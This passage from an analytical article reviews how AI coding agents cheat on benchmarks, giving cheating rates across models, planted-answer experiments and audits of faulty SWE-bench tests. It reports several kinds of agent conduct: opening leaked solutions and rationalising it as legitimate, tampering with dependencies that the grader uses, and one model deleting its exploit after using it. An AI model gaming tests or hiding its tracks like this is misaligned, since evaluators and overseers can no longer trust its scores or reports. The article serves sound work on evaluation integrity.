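| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

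Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because a benchmark designer can tell agents not to cheat but can't warn them about a leak that nobody has noticed. The general warning not to cheat roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often when given it. In one run, Gemini reasoned about whether using the planted solution counted as hacking and concluded that it was legitimate problem-solving.

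Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because the monitoring detects only access to the folder and misses other forms of cheating. That holds for reward hacking in general, but the rates could overstate deliberate cheating. According to the paper, a notice in the folder told agents not to explore it, but the text of the notice in the appendix only explains what the files are for. An agent with no other warning could have opened the files while looking around, and the monitoring recorded access whether or not the agent used what it found. In the runs with a general warning, half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run.

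In one final report, Claude Opus 5 disclosed what it had done and offered to redo the task without the file. An automatic grader would still award the point. The experiment gives no comparison of scores with and without the planted files, so it measures how readily agents open leaked answers but not how much their scores would rise.

How often a model cheats also depends on the test. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on two other benchmarks of reward hacking. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by violating the instructions, all four cheated on at least 78% of tasks. On EvilGenie, none cheated on more than 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench, so no single rate describes how much a model cheats.

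### Finding answers and forging results

In most of these cases the agent finds an answer, whereas the Berkeley exploits on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench forged the test results. There is less evidence that agents forge results in ordinary runs, although METR has reported agents altering graders, which is similar.

When Dan and colleagues blocked internet access, some agents that could no longer download a fix altered the stored copies of outside software that the project depended on, or supplied a fabricated version. These changes did not appear in the agent's patch, but they could affect the tests because the grader ran in the same container. This suggests that agents may tamper with the environment when they can't get the answers online, so blocking the internet is not enough to prevent cheating. Dan and colleagues now apply each patch in a fresh container and run the tests there.

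Other experiments ask models to cheat, so they measure what models can do when instructed. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), for example, added a hacking request to 1,860 command-line tasks, ran more than 40,000 trials, and confirmed that 331 of the tasks (18%) were hackable. These results can help people repair benchmarks, but we can't use them to estimate how often a model would cheat unprompted.

Rajan also asked for attacks on the harness of Terminal-Bench 4.1, which grades in a separate container. Apart from one way around a proof checker, no attack on the test program, the score file or the submitted files succeeded. This is the best available sign that separate grading works against the kind of exploit the Berkeley team used.

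### OpenAI's audits concern a different problem

News reports often mention OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified alongside the Berkeley results, but the audit was about faulty tests and contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82. Because of how the sample was chosen, that percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems are about 16% of the 500.

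In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests demanded a particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not mention, and another 5.1% had other faults. Tests with either of the first two faults reject correct solutions, but Wang and colleagues reverse this in their introduction, where they write that the flawed tests could pass incorrect solutions.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some official fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Unlike the faulty tests, this contamination raises scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which the company estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. It then withdrew its recommendation.

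Weak tests can inflate a score even if no agent cheats. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified and regraded the agents on its leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 74.4% to 58.0%, and the other agents listed lost between about 13 and 19 points. These drops are about as large as those on SWE-bench Pro when agents were blocked from copying answers, but most agents kept nearly the same rank because the weak tests had raised every agent's score.

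Faulty tests also make cheating harder to estimate. If a test requires a detail that the instructions leave out, copying the official fix may be the only reliable way to pass. If OpenAI is right that 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken, Claude Opus 4.8's score of 87.1% must include at least 17 points from broken tasks. It may have passed some of them honestly, by a lucky guess or because the tests were too lenient. But some of the 14 points it lost in Cursor's strict harness were probably on tasks that an honest agent could not be expected to pass, so the lower score may understate its ability.

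The revised SWE-bench Pro deals with both problems. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and blocked all network access except to the model. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the remaining 642 tasks. When they left the network open, the model contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs. A leading agent can evidently score very high without access to the answers. Some of its passing patches may still be wrong, since Rajan found incorrect patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the revised benchmark.

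### Objections to the April report

Some critics of the April report dismissed the exploits as ordinary software faults. They argued that any company willing to forge a test log could more easily invent a score. This is a fair point about developers who decide to cheat, but in the cases above the agent did so during the run. All Cursor gained from Composer 2.5's copying was a score that it now considers unreliable.

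Broadly speaking, nobody designed these benchmarks to withstand an adversary. That is a reasonable defence of the people who wrote SWE-bench in 2023, but a weaker defence of using the same harness today, because training can teach models to look for shortcuts. In an early training run described in *Maco-RL* (2026), the model used exposed answers in 12.33% of all attempts at one set of coding tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 60 training environments revealed the reference answer in some form. In one of them, the model had fetched material from the internet in 11 of the 19 attempts that received full marks.

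Both development teams found these leaks and fixed the environments. A model trained without such fixes can exploit flaws in a benchmark even if its developers want an honest score.

The strongest objection is that AI laboratories already check their results by blocking known leaks and reading transcripts (the records of what an agent did). There is good evidence that some do. OpenAI published two audits that undermined benchmarks it had recommended, and Cursor reported the problem with its own model. But checking is uneven. IQuest-Coder-V1's score was public before the copying became known. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, noticed during training that the model read protected files, and added a filter and an LLM judge to discourage this. The model's score still fell by 21 points when Zheng and colleagues closed the routes to the answers.

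### What transcripts can and cannot reveal

A transcript is good evidence of copying if the agent found the answer during the run. A reviewer can see that it downloaded a fix, and software can compare the downloaded text with the agent's patch. A complete record can also reveal an exploit that left no trace in the container. Wang and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview once deleted its exploit after using it. Someone who inspected only the final files might have missed it.

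It is harder to decide whether an agent cheated knowingly. Two researchers on Luo and colleagues' study independently sorted 39 runs into earned passes, violations and other unearned passes. They agreed on 31, and the study's automatic judges gave the same verdict as they did on all 31. This suggests the judges are reliable in clear cases, but the researchers had no agreed answer for the other eight, where a reliable judge would be most useful.

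Memorised answers are even harder to detect, because the agent doesn't have to open or download anything. Sometimes the model's reasoning reveals them. On one SWE-bench Verified task, GPT-5.2 recalled which version of the software had introduced a feature that the tests required but the description never mentioned. A model that wrote the correct code from memory without showing this in its reasoning would appear to have solved the task itself.

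Researchers also can't tell from a transcript whether the agent would have solved the task without the answer it found. To find out, they have to run the task again with the answer out of reach, and their first attempt to block access may fail. In one SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues removed the official fix from the project history and confirmed that the original method of finding it no longer worked. They then ran the task seven more times, and in one run the agent found a copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the container.
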